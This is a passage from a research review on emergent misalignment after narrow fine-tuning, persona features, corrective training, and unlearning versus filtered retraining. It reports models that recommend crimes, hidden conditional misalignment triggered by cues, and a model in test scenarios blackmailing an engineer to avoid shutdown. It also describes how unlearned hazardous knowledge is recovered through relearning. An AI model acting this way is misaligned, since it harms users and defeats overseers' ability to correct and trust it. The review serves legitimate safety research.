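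The reported rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley's team found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions, but in only 6% on a wider set of 48 fixed in advance. Most later studies score answers the same way. A second model grades each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and, to exclude gibberish, at least 50 for coherence.

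In a control experiment, the users in the training examples said they wanted insecure code for a computer security course. The code was nearly identical, but the broad misalignment largely disappeared, so the effect depended on the code's apparent purpose as well as the code itself.

Other kinds of bad example have the same effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI caused broad misalignment by training models on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects. When they asked a model trained on wrong car-maintenance advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Training on correct advice about the same subjects did not cause misalignment. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers did. A reward is a single number that carries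 far less information than a written example, so it must take little information to make a model broadly misaligned.

### A smaller change can spread further

Wang and colleagues report that Edward Turner's team produced emergent misalignment with a rank-one adapter on a single matrix. Such an adapter may have only about 10,000 weights, in a model with 14 billion.

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, found a case in which smaller changes did more harm. They used adapters of different ranks to train Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, on the insecure code. At rank 1, 10.4% of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned. The figure fell to 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64, and was about 0.3% with full fine-tuning.

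Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a rank-one adapter is too small to hold a solution specific to writing insecure code, whereas a larger adapter has room for one. With the small adapter, it is easier to fit the examples by strengthening a bad character that the model can already represent, and that character then appears in other conversations.

The experiment had only one training run at each rank, although the contrast between rank 32 and full fine-tuning held in four of five repeated runs. The rank-64 adapters also fitted the training data better than the rank-1 adapters, so some of the difference may come from how thoroughly the model learned the task. In related models with 7 and 14 billion weights, misalignment stayed low at every rank. When Drake and Eberstadt switched from insecure code to bad medical advice, the fully fine-tuned 32-billion-weight model gave misaligned answers about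 22% of the time.

Making the change larger therefore doesn't reliably prevent narrow training from changing behaviour broadly. Developers also can't assume that a low-rank adapter is safer because it has lower rank and trains fewer weights.

### Why the effect spreads

Nadaf sorts the explanations into two families. On the *accumulation* account, the spread is a by-product of training, because some of the weight changes that help the model write insecure code also affect unrelated behaviour, much as overlapping keys spread the effect of an edited fact. On the *inference* account, bad examples are evidence about who is writing. People who write maliciously on one subject often do so on others, so a model can predict text better if it represents the kind of author separately from the topic. Training on insecure code shifts that representation, which affects the model's behaviour on every topic.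 The educational control favours the inference account, because code that someone requested for a security course is little evidence that its author is malicious.

Wang and colleagues looked inside GPT-4o for a persona that could explain why training on bad advice makes the model broadly misaligned. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks down a model's internal activity into many features, each active on only some kinds of text, and compared these features before and after the training. The feature with the strongest control over misalignment is normally active on speech by morally questionable characters, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

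OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) reports that training on bad advice also weakens features associated with a helpful assistant. Restoring just one of these features while the models ran reduced misalignment to below 1% in all the misaligned models, and they remained coherent. Because this is steering, the misalignment would presumably return once the steering stopped.

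Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject the persona account in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They collected 822 real user prompts that a model could answer harmfully, and used the original model's internal activity to measure how far each prompt was from the fine-tuning examples. After fine-tuning, answers to the closest prompts were the most harmful. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning.

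Li and colleagues also found that the same content produced about half as much misalignment when they presented it as code instead of advice. They then extracted the direction in each model's activity that separated misaligned answers from aligned ones. In one model, the directions learned from medical and financial advice were similar, with a cosine of 0.77 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). The directions learned from medical advice and insecure code were nearly at right angles, with a cosine of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made that model more misaligned. Removing a misalignment direction found in one model could therefore make another model worse.

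Part of the correlation may reflect the type of prompt. In three of the four datasets, open-ended prompts tended to lie closer to the training examples, and they leave more room for a harmful answer. This doesn't explain the result for insecure code, where open-ended prompts showed no such tendency. Distance also predicts where misalignment will appear without explaining why training on bad medical advice should lead to harmful answers on other subjects. A persona that some prompts bring out more than others would produce the same correlation. Li and colleagues object that models instructed to play an evil character show no such trend, but a character learned in training may not behave like one assigned by an instruction.

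### Blocking the persona and cutting it out

Nadaf tested the persona account by intervening on the supposed persona. The test used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and had three steps.

1. The untouched model read the same answer twice, after an instruction that described the speaker as either dangerously reckless or carefully cautious. The words of the answer were identical, so the difference in internal activity came from the supposed speaker.

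2. Nadaf repeated this for four unrelated subjects and kept the four main directions of difference for each. These small subspaces overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would, which suggested a shared core.

3. Nadaf fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing the shared core from its activity throughout the training.

The blocking reduced the model's rate of misaligned answers to general questions from 27.7% to zero. Blocking a random subspace of the same size left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the core to the untouched model raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%.

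This is strong evidence that the subspace helps cause the spread, but the intervention wasn't narrow. It also affected the behaviour that the examples were meant to teach, as the model's score for giving bad advice in the subject it had trained on fell from 0.902 to 0.000. As Nadaf writes, "The intervention is not behavioral surgery." This score and the score for the spread come from the same alignment scale, so anything that makes the model better behaved overall will lower both. Blocking the subspace may have removed a tendency towards misalignment or the ability to represent a bad character at all, and the experiment can't distinguish these.

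Removing the same subspace while the finished model ran eliminated only about 36% of the misalignment. Nadaf then left the training unchanged and edited the weights afterwards, which is the closest equivalent of an operation, but three such edits failed.

- Nadaf tried to separate the general disposition from the model's ability to portray a bad character, and to remove only the disposition. The ability suffered more than the disposition did.

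- Nadaf subtracted the part of the weight change that lay along the persona directions. It made up only 0.3% of the change, and removing it did not reduce misalignment.

- Nadaf altered selected weights so that they could no longer write into the persona subspace. About 97% of the persona then reappeared inside the space that the edit had supposedly cleared. The dose of injected persona needed to bring back misalignment was the same as in the unedited model.

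Nadaf found a subspace that controls the behaviour but couldn't find the weights to change. Similarly, experiments on facts showed that the layer where a model recalls a fact isn't always the best one to edit.

These results come from one model with 14 billion weights, trained with adapters. All three edits also used the same method to translate a direction in the model's activity into weights. Fine-tuning concentrates its changes in a different set of weight directions, which Nadaf did not edit after training, so a better-aimed edit might still work. Nadaf also did not reproduce Betley's control result. The insecure-code models gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, while those trained on the educational version did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time.

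Intervening during training can also backfire. Drake and Eberstadt steered models away from a misalignment direction while training them on bad medical advice. Misalignment rose from about 19% to 28% in the 32-billion-weight model, and from about 24% to 50% in one with 7 billion. Steering in random directions didn't raise it. Nadaf's method, which prevented misalignment, removes a subspace, whereas steering pushes the model's activity opposite to the misalignment direction, and training may compensate for that push.

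### What a single misalignment rate hides

A developer needs a good measure of side effects to compare two interventions, and the eight questions usually used to test for misalignment are a poor one. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that the result depends on the questions, the judging model and the score at which an answer counts as misaligned. A model that has only become less capable can also look misaligned, because it gives more wrong answers.

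Their benchmark, EMERGE, measures eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them). It leaves out prompts on the subject of the fine-tuning and tests general ability alongside behaviour. For each behaviour, the benchmark reports

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before).

If a model is deceptive in 60% of cases before fine-tuning and 80% afterwards, the shift is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5, which is the increase divided by the largest increase possible. This scaling makes behaviours with different starting points easier to compare, but it can make a change look large when the behaviour was already common. The models tested were deceptive in 46% to 70% of cases before fine-tuning.

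Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets, giving 104 combinations. The eight-question rate tracked the average shift in behaviour well, with a rank correlation of 0.84, but was much less informative about which behaviours had changed. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.2 on at least one behaviour. Models fine-tuned on insecure code averaged 0.00 on the eight questions, so a developer who relied on those questions would have missed a shift of 0.18 in discrimination.

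Models also vary widely in how easily they become misaligned. The average shift was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The two newest models had the smallest shifts, which is encouraging, but the differences may have other causes. The adapters didn't change an important part of Qwen3.8-27B's unusual design, so the fine-tuning may have had less effect on that model. Ministral lost nearly seven percentage points of general ability, which may account for some of its apparent misalignment. Each combination had only one training run, so repeating the runs could change the ranking.

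### How little training reverses it

A few examples can also help a developer correct a model. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, misalignment on their test had fallen to 0.1%. Training it instead on correct health advice, which was unrelated to the original fault, reduced misalignment to 0.5% in the same number of steps.

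This small intervention fixed most of the visible problem, but on a wider set of tests, some behaviours had still not returned to their original levels after 180 steps. The model corrected with health advice also wrote more insecure code than the one corrected with secure code. The health advice seems to have suppressed the broader misalignment without fully correcting the narrow fault that caused it. Wang and colleagues warn against assuming that light fine-tuning will fix other kinds of misalignment.

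A more serious problem is that the misalignment may survive in situations the tests don't cover. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The corrected models could pass the standard questions but still give misaligned answers when a prompt resembled the bad training data, for example by asking for the answer as a Python string. The correction is a little like endovascular aneurysm repair, which leaves the weak wall of the artery in place.

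Mixing good and bad examples from the start had the same result. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest for harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. GPT-4.1, trained on a mixture with 20% insecure code, gave misaligned answers 31.2% of the time when it had to follow a code-like template and at most 2.1% of the time on the ordinary questions.

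Even training on the educational control data made GPT-4.1 misaligned, but the misalignment appeared only when the test prompts contained cues from the training examples.

Dubiński and colleagues still think such corrections can be worthwhile, because they often eliminate misalignment in ordinary use and make it less common when the cue is present. But a developer correcting an accidental fault may not know which training examples caused it, and so may not know which cue to test. Examining the model's internal features might help. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the toxic-persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, even though the misalignment score was still zero. Dubiński and colleagues found conditional misalignment at the same 5%, so the feature may have been detecting something that the ordinary questions missed.

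### Corrections that carry over

A correction can also fail by being too narrow. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, encountered this problem when trying to stop the model from misbehaving in fictional workplace scenarios (*Teaching Claude Why*, 2026). In one scenario, the model learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair, which gives it an opportunity for blackmail. They compared several kinds of training and measured how often the model took the unethical option in three such scenarios.

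The developers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting temptations similar to those in the test, which reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also discussed the ethical reasons for its choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much of this data. However, training on these test-like cases did not improve the model's results on separate automated audits. It had almost eliminated the symptom that the developers were measuring, which left them less able to detect the rest of the problem.

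In the better training data, the user rather than the AI faces an ethical dilemma, and the assistant gives careful advice. Training on about 3 million word fragments of this advice worked as well on the original test as training on 85 million fragments of test-like cases, and the resulting model also did better on a wider assessment of misaligned behaviour. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its *constitution*, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave, and without this step the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

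Kutasov and colleagues think the advice works because it teaches the model why some actions are better than others. This is plausible, but the advice also covered more varied situations than the test-like cases did, and the experiments don't fully separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of the variety. In another experiment, training a model on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a smaller model, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, whereas many of the edited facts disappeared under later fine-tuning.

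Anthropic's team considers narrow training sensible for a narrow fault, such as susceptibility to one particular jailbreak (a trick for getting past a model's safeguards), but they regarded the blackmail as a sign of a much broader fault. The developer has to judge how broad a fault is before choosing the correction, just as the smaller operation in the SHAPE trial suited only women whose tumours doctors already knew to be small.

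Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, offer more evidence that a short correction can work if its target is broad enough. They had AI agents search for ways to reduce ten faults, including deception, sycophancy and hallucination, in open models with roughly two to seven billion weights. Each attempt used about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or train on the test questions, and an automatic check rejected any method that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

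For each fault, the agents tried to improve the model's results on three to five tests at once. A correction's score on each test was the share of the gap it closed between the original model's behaviour and perfect behaviour. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, so closing half the gap on two tests and none on a third would score zero. This stopped the agents from improving the result on one test and ignoring the others.

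For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved behaviour on a test the agents had never seen. The selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times as large and reduced misbehaviour in nearly all of the longer simulated conversations the researchers used as a final check. When the agents optimised only one test, the improvement did not carry over, which fits Anthropic's experience with the blackmail scenarios. The methods also beat proposals from 28 experienced safety researchers, though the humans had no chance to revise their ideas after seeing results.

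The improvements were partial. In two comparison runs on sycophancy, the agents' full system closed 23% and 29% of the gap. Chen and colleagues tested for only a few kinds of lost ability and did not check whether the improvements would persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

The researchers then tried correcting a much stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours on the work. Because fixing one fault can worsen another, the researchers rejected any correction that significantly worsened any of the ten faults. The best correction used about 2,400 examples, and the corrected model scored 65% on alignment, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. By comparison, the developers of Tülu 3, an open model, used about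 300,000 pairs of answers in their alignment training.

This is one of the few direct comparisons between a small behavioural correction and a much larger one, and the small correction came close to matching the larger one. The comparison somewhat favours the small correction, because the agent targeted the same ten faults that the score measures, while Anthropic's full training had many other aims. The early version had also already been trained on some alignment-related data, so the 2,400 examples do not account for the whole result.

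A small correction can teach a model different things depending on its earlier training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the models' intended behaviour before giving them examples to imitate. Models given identical examples could end up with different values, depending on which documents they had trained on first.

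## Removing knowledge: unlearning compared with retraining on filtered data

Sometimes a developer wants to remove knowledge from a model altogether. People may have a legal right to the deletion of their personal data, and a company that publishes a model's weights may not want them to contain knowledge of dangerous biology. The developer can try unlearning, or can retrain on filtered data to produce a model that never learned from the unwanted material. The first premise of the argument from surgery, that the narrow intervention achieves the goal as well as retraining would, is hard to satisfy here. After unlearning, a model may stop giving the unwanted answers but still contain the knowledge, and later training may bring the answers back, much as cancer returned more often after keyhole surgery than after open surgery in the LACC trial.

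### Exact and approximate unlearning

The starting weights and the order of the data are random, so the same training procedure can produce different models, each with some probability. *Exact unlearning* means that, after the deletion, each possible model is as likely as if the developer had trained without the deleted data from the start, so nobody could tell from the model that the data had ever been used.

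*Approximate unlearning* allows two tolerances, ε and δ. Regehr, Kamath and Lowy (2026), in *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses*, use a standard definition. Let *U* be the model after the deletion, and let *R* be the model that the same procedure gives when the deleted data was never included. For every set *E* of possible models,

Pr(*U* in *E*) ≤ e^ε · Pr(*R* in *E*) + δ,

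and the same must hold with *U* and *R* exchanged.

Suppose 20% of models trained without the data would complete a certain private sentence correctly. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, at most 20% × 1.105, or about 22.1%, of the unlearned models may do so. Raising δ to 0.01 raises this limit by one percentage point. If ε is 10, the multiplier is about 22,000, so the guarantee no longer limits how often the model completes the sentence.

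Retraining from scratch without the data meets the definition with both tolerances at zero, so researchers use it as the reference standard. Developers can also prepare for deletions in advance with differential privacy, which adds enough randomness during training to hide the influence of any group of examples up to a certain size. The model then needs no further change when a deletion request arrives, but it is less accurate because the randomness has to hide every group that someone might ask to delete.

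Regehr and colleagues asked whether any method can give a more accurate model than retraining does. For a model with *d* weights and *n* training examples, of which the developer may have to delete up to *m*, they prove that the lowest achievable excess error is roughly proportional to

1/*n* + (*m*/*n*)² e^(−2ε/(*d* + 2)).

The first term is the ordinary error from learning on a limited sample, and the second is the extra error from deletion. For retraining, the second term is (*m*/*n*)², where *m* is the number of deletions and *n* is the number of examples. With a million examples and 10,000 deletions, the second term is a hundred times the first.

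Another method can reduce this cost substantially only if the tolerance ε is larger than roughly *d*, the number of weights. For a model with billions of weights, ε would have to be in the billions, which would make the guarantee meaningless. The method that Regehr and colleagues propose for such loose tolerances computes the retrained solution as one of its steps, then usually returns a model close to the one trained on all the data.

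#### Why language models have no such guarantee

The theorem applies only to bowl-shaped problems, in which training has a single best solution. Deleting *m* examples then moves that solution by at most

2*Lm* / (μ(*n* − *m*)),

where *L* limits how steeply the error on any one example can change and μ is the bowl's minimum curvature. The flatter the bowl, the further the solution can move, and as μ approaches zero the limit disappears. The error surface of a neural network has flat stretches and many separate low points, so this bound doesn't apply to it. Deleting a few examples could in principle send training to a quite different solution.

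Language model researchers rely on tests to judge unlearning. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, count unlearning as successful if the model behaves similarly to one retrained without the data. This is a weaker standard than exact unlearning, since two models can give the same answers but respond differently to further training.

Some methods come very close to the weaker standard. *Spectral Unlearning* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested several on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors, and combined measures of memorisation, privacy and usefulness into one score. A Llama model with three billion weights scored 0.08 before unlearning, the best unlearned models scored 0.73, and a reference model trained without the deleted authors scored 0.74. Training a reference model is practical in this test because the original model learns about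 the authors in a short round of fine-tuning that is easy to repeat.

### How RMU works

Most of the comparisons with filtered retraining use representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Nathaniel Li and colleagues introduced in 2024. RMU works on a model's hidden states and has four steps.

1. The developer collects a *forget set*, for instance papers on dangerous biology, and a *retain set* of text that the model should still handle normally.

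2. The developer chooses a layer and draws a random direction *u*, which stays fixed from then on.

3. Gradient descent adjusts the weights so that, when the model reads forget text, its hidden state at that layer moves towards *cu*, where the number *c* sets the length.

4. The same training penalises any movement of the hidden states on retain text away from their original values.

As Choi and colleagues write it, the quantity to minimise is

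average over forget text of ‖*h*(*x*) − *cu*‖² + α × average over retain text of ‖*h*(*x*) − *h*₀(*x*)‖²,

where *h*(*x*) is the current hidden state for text *x*, *h*₀(*x*) is the original one, and α sets the penalty for side effects. Suppose a hidden state has only two entries and the target *cu* is (0, 5). A forget passage with the state (3, 1) contributes 3² + 4² = 25. A retain passage whose state has moved from (2, 2) to (2, 3) contributes α.

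After this training, the later layers receive nearly the same meaningless signal from different passages about dangerous biology, so the model answers badly. But the formula doesn't reward erasing what those layers could do with a proper signal. RMU may therefore block access to the knowledge but leave it in the weights.

Unlearning can considerably damage a model's other knowledge. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), applying RMU to Llama 3.1 8B lowered its accuracy on a test of hazardous biology from 64.0% to 26.7%, close to random guessing, but also lowered its accuracy on MMLU, the broad test of knowledge, from 65.1% to 45.5%. Applying RMU more gently does less damage but also removes less. *Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) reports that RMU lowered the MMLU accuracy of a model with 14 billion weights by less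 than one point, but lowered its accuracy on a computer-security test only from 58.3% to 47.9%.

### Testing whether the knowledge has gone

A *relearning test* measures how much of the removed knowledge comes back after further training, or how much training it takes to bring it back. Any model can learn biology from enough biology text, so recovery alone is weak evidence that the knowledge was still in the model. The evidence is stronger when an unlearned model recovers much faster than a model that never saw the material.

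Xiao and colleagues used another method to test whether a model was remembering facts or learning them again. They divided the unwanted facts into two groups with as little shared information as possible, unlearned both, and then measured how far training on the first group restored accuracy on the second. After unlearning with RMU, this training raised accuracy on the second group from 26.7% to 49.8% for biology and from 28.7% to 54.6% for computer security, where accuracy before unlearning was 57.6%. The training hadn't taught the facts in the second group, so much of that knowledge must have survived the unlearning.

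Knowledge can also return when nobody is trying to restore it. Yoon and colleagues had a model unlearn the names of some of TOFU's invented authors, then trained it on two kinds of harmless questions. One kind was about the same authors but worded differently, such as where an author was born. The other asked for different authors' full names, in the same form as the unlearned questions. The questions about different authors consistently brought back more of the forgotten names. With one unlearning method, they restored names after a few updates, while the questions about the same authors restored none.

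A company could therefore undo unlearning just by fine-tuning the model on the company's own forms and templates. Yoon and colleagues reduced the problem by rewriting the forget set in many ways before unlearning. This also made unlearning faster and less harmful to the rest of the model.

### Direct comparisons with filtered retraining

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) compared RMU with filtered retraining on the same small model. They trained networks with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. A weak filter left out articles a classifier labelled as biology. A strict filter also left out medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment, much as a surgeon takes a margin of healthy tissue around a tumour. A fourth model learned by *selective gradient masking*, a method that confines knowledge to removable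 weights.

The researchers then trained each model further on a mix of biology and other text until it predicted biology text as well as a model trained on the unfiltered data.

| | Training steps to recover | Biology text needed (word fragments) |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

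The original training text contained about 137 million fragments of biology (3.7% of 3.7 billion). The strictly filtered model needed about two-thirds of that amount to catch up, as one might expect of a model learning the subject with some help from its general knowledge. The RMU model needed less than a tenth, which is too little for it to have been learning biology from scratch.

#### Filtering words instead of documents

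*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) reports a larger set of experiments with more mixed results. Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and tried to remove knowledge of medicine while keeping knowledge of biology. They compared three filters. The first removes whole documents. The other two work on individual word fragments, or tokens, so they can take a medical phrase out of a news story and keep the rest. With *loss masking*, the model still reads the medical tokens but isn't trained to predict them. *Token removal* replaces them with a placeholder, so the model never reads them either.

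To label the tokens, Rathi and Radford first used sparse autoencoder features to mark medical passages in a sample of documents. They then trained a much smaller classifier on that sample and ran it over the whole training text, which took a small fraction of the compute used for pretraining.

At 1.8 billion weights, the RMU model needed 13 times fewer tokens of medical text to recover than the token-removal model, three times fewer than the loss-masking model, but only 1.5 times fewer than the document-filtered model. RMU's disadvantage grew with model size: larger models of every kind recovered with less text relative to their pretraining, but the decline was steepest after RMU. Before any further training, the RMU model had been much worse at predicting medical text than the filtered models, so judging the methods by their immediate effect would have favored the least durable one.

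The small advantage of document filtering shows that retraining from scratch isn't enough by itself. If the filter leaves medical phrases in other documents, the new model learns from them. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, got a better result by filtering whole documents. Rathi and Radford report that its filtered model, with 6.9 billion weights, was ten times as resistant to further training as the best safeguards added after training. Stricter filtering may explain the difference. Rathi and Radford set their filter to balance missed documents against wrongly removed ones, while the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the hazardous biology documents. According to Shilov and colleagues, only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous, and it removed more than 8% of the training data.

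Filtering also has side effects, although they were mild in Rathi and Radford's largest models. The token-filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams. Compared with models trained on unfiltered data, they did slightly worse in biology and equally well in other subjects. Their open-ended answers about medicine were often nonsense, such as "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

Rathi and Radford tested whether a model has to know a dangerous subject to recognise and refuse questions about it. They trained the models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The token-removal model refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing other questions noticeably more often. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think token-filtered models learn to separate familiar text from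 unfamiliar text. That would be enough to refuse a whole subject but not to tell two removed subjects apart, and their models were indeed poor at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease.

These experiments used harmless subjects as stand-ins for dangerous ones, and the models are tiny by current standards. Still, the evidence against the first premise is strong in the case of RMU, since two teams using different subjects and filters both found its effects easier to reverse than those of filtered retraining. How much this matters depends on who can train the model, and anyone can if its weights are public. If the developer keeps the weights private, the main risks are the developer's own later training and users who find prompts that draw the knowledge out.

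### Between unlearning and retraining

#### Confining knowledge to removable weights

Selective gradient masking avoids the problem of localisation because developers choose in advance where the knowledge will go. In the Wikipedia experiment, Shilov and colleagues reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP units in each layer for biology. They then trained the model differently on each of three kinds of text.

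- Text with a biology label updated only the reserved weights.
- A tenth of the other text passed through the network with the reserved weights switched off, so the rest of the network learned to work without them.
- All remaining text updated the whole network in the usual way.

At the end, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero. This is a very small weight edit, but it works only because they prepared for it throughout pretraining.

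Labelling mistakes do less harm with this method than with a filter. Once the reserved weights have begun to specialise in biology, an unlabelled biology passage mostly updates those weights. Shilov and colleagues measured this by trying to remove Spanish from a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They left 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled, about 144 million fragments. After the reserved weights were removed, the model's Spanish was as good as that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 fragments of Spanish, so less than 1% of the unlabelled material had leaked into the rest of the network. A filter relying on the same labels would have let all of it through. The leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights, although this is a narrow range from which to predict the behaviour of a large model.

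Masking slowed training on general knowledge by about 5% or 6%, and the finished model was slightly worse overall. Weaker models also relearn more slowly, which may explain part of the masked model's resistance. Shilov and colleagues compared the masked model with a weakly filtered model of equal general ability, and the two followed much the same recovery curve in the later stages of relearning.

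A developer can keep two versions of such a model, one with the reserved weights for trusted users and one without them for everyone else. But masking can't correct a model already trained in the ordinary way. The developer has to foresee which knowledge will be unwanted, so for a fault that nobody predicted, the choice is still between unlearning and retraining.

#### Distilling an unlearned model

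Distillation can start from a finished model, the teacher. The developer trains a second model, the student, to reproduce the teacher's output probabilities. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee and colleagues first used RMU or another method to suppress an ability in the teacher, then trained a student from random weights on the teacher's outputs. They did this for language, with models trained on Korean and English, and for arithmetic.

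If RMU only blocks access to some knowledge, that knowledge stays in the teacher's weights but has little effect on its outputs. The student learns only from those outputs, so it should acquire the suppressed behaviour without the hidden knowledge. The experiments support this. Rathi and Radford describe the result as matching a model trained only on harmless data.

The developer doesn't have to filter the training text, since the student can train on all of it and learn only what the teacher still predicts. But Lee and colleagues didn't save compute this way, because they gave each student as many training steps as the original pretraining had taken, and the teacher also had to process the text. This kind of distillation starts from random weights, so it is a form of retraining in which the unlearned model serves as the filter.

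### Recent gains in unlearning

Newer methods suggest that RMU's weakness isn't inevitable. Xiao and colleagues examined why relearning works so quickly. Most of the variation in a model's internal activity lies along a few main directions, which many different texts share. Ordinary unlearning mostly changes the activity along these directions, and further training on similar text often reversed more than 90% of that change. In a simplified mathematical model of training, the share of the change that relearning reverses along a given direction is about

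1 − e^(−*c*σ²*T*),

where σ² is the amount of variation along the direction, *T* is the number of training steps and *c* is a constant. If *c*σ²*T* is 3 for a main direction, relearning reverses 95% of the change. For a direction with a hundredth of the variation, the exponent is 0.03, and relearning reverses only 3%.

Minor component unlearning therefore leaves the main directions out of the calculation and concentrates the change in the others. It worked best when added to two existing techniques. One, MLP Breaking, pushes the outputs of the MLPs away from their original directions. The other, CIR, removes the main directions from each update to the weights. The table gives Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on the divided biology facts, where lower is better, and on MMLU, where higher is better.

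| | Biology after unlearning | Biology after relearning | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.0% | – | 65.1% |
| RMU | 26.7% | 49.8% | 45.5% |
| MLP Breaking | 29.9% | 58.8% | 58.7% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 22.1% | 29.7% | 64.8% |
| The same, with minor component unlearning | 22.8% | 26.4% | 64.5% |

With all three techniques, very little of the knowledge returned, and the model lost less than one point on MMLU. CIR produced most of the improvement on biology, while minor component unlearning added more on the computer-security test, lowering accuracy after relearning from 37.2% to 31.6%. These are strong results for a narrow intervention. But Xiao and colleagues did not compare their models with one retrained on filtered data, and they measured recovery after only one kind of further training, so prompts designed to draw out hidden knowledge might still succeed.

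Chen, Hsieh and colleagues did include a model trained without the unwanted data. They used TOFU again and averaged the results over three kinds of further training. The table shows the results for their Llama model with one billion weights. Recovery measures how much of the forgotten text the model can reproduce after the further training, and distance measures how far unlearning moved the weights. FRP, or forget–retain pruning, is their own method.

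| | Recovery | Usefulness | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without the data | 0.072 | 0.591 | – |
| RMU | 0.525 | 0.594 | 0.8 |
| Selective pruning, an earlier method | 0.203 | 0.513 | 120.6 |
| FRP, strongest setting | 0.085 | 0.444 | 111.5 |
| FRP, gentler setting | 0.157 | 0.517 | 81.4 |

FRP sets weights to zero if they matter much more for the text to be forgotten than for other text. At its strongest setting, the model resisted relearning almost as well as the one trained without the data, but lost about a quarter of its usefulness. The gentler setting preserved more of the usefulness, but the model relearned more of the removed knowledge. RMU kept the model as useful as the reference model, but the removed knowledge was easy to relearn.

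FRP, the durable correction, moved the weights more than a hundred times as far as RMU did. But distance alone doesn't make a correction last, since selective pruning moved the weights further than FRP and was less durable. Across the experiments with other methods, distance had almost no relation to how much knowledge returned (a rank correlation of −0.10). A measure of whether the change fell on the right weights correlated much more strongly with how much returned (−0.74).

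Chen, Hsieh and colleagues' explanation is that further training can change a weight only if the training text activates the input to that weight. If only the forgotten text activates the inputs to the edited weights, ordinary training does not undo the edit. The protection weakens when the further training includes the forgotten material. Locating the target helped in these experiments, unlike in several of the experiments on editing facts and skills.

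Unlearning is catching up with filtered retraining, and the first premise may eventually hold for some kinds of knowledge. But so far, the most durable methods either have not been compared with a retrained model or have reduced the model's general ability.

### What filtering misses

Filtered retraining can also fail to remove a capability, because a model can learn things nobody deliberately taught it. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that learned some basic French from short French quotations in a few of its English training documents. A model may need only traces of a subject to learn it, and a larger model may need fewer. Some texts also contribute to a capability without containing any of the knowledge a filter looks for.

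A stricter filter catches more of these traces but also removes useful material. Shilov and colleagues' strict filter removed more biology knowledge than the weak one, but also more knowledge of medicine and chemistry. They note that filtered models can still use dangerous information that someone supplies in the conversation, and they expect the same of their masked models.

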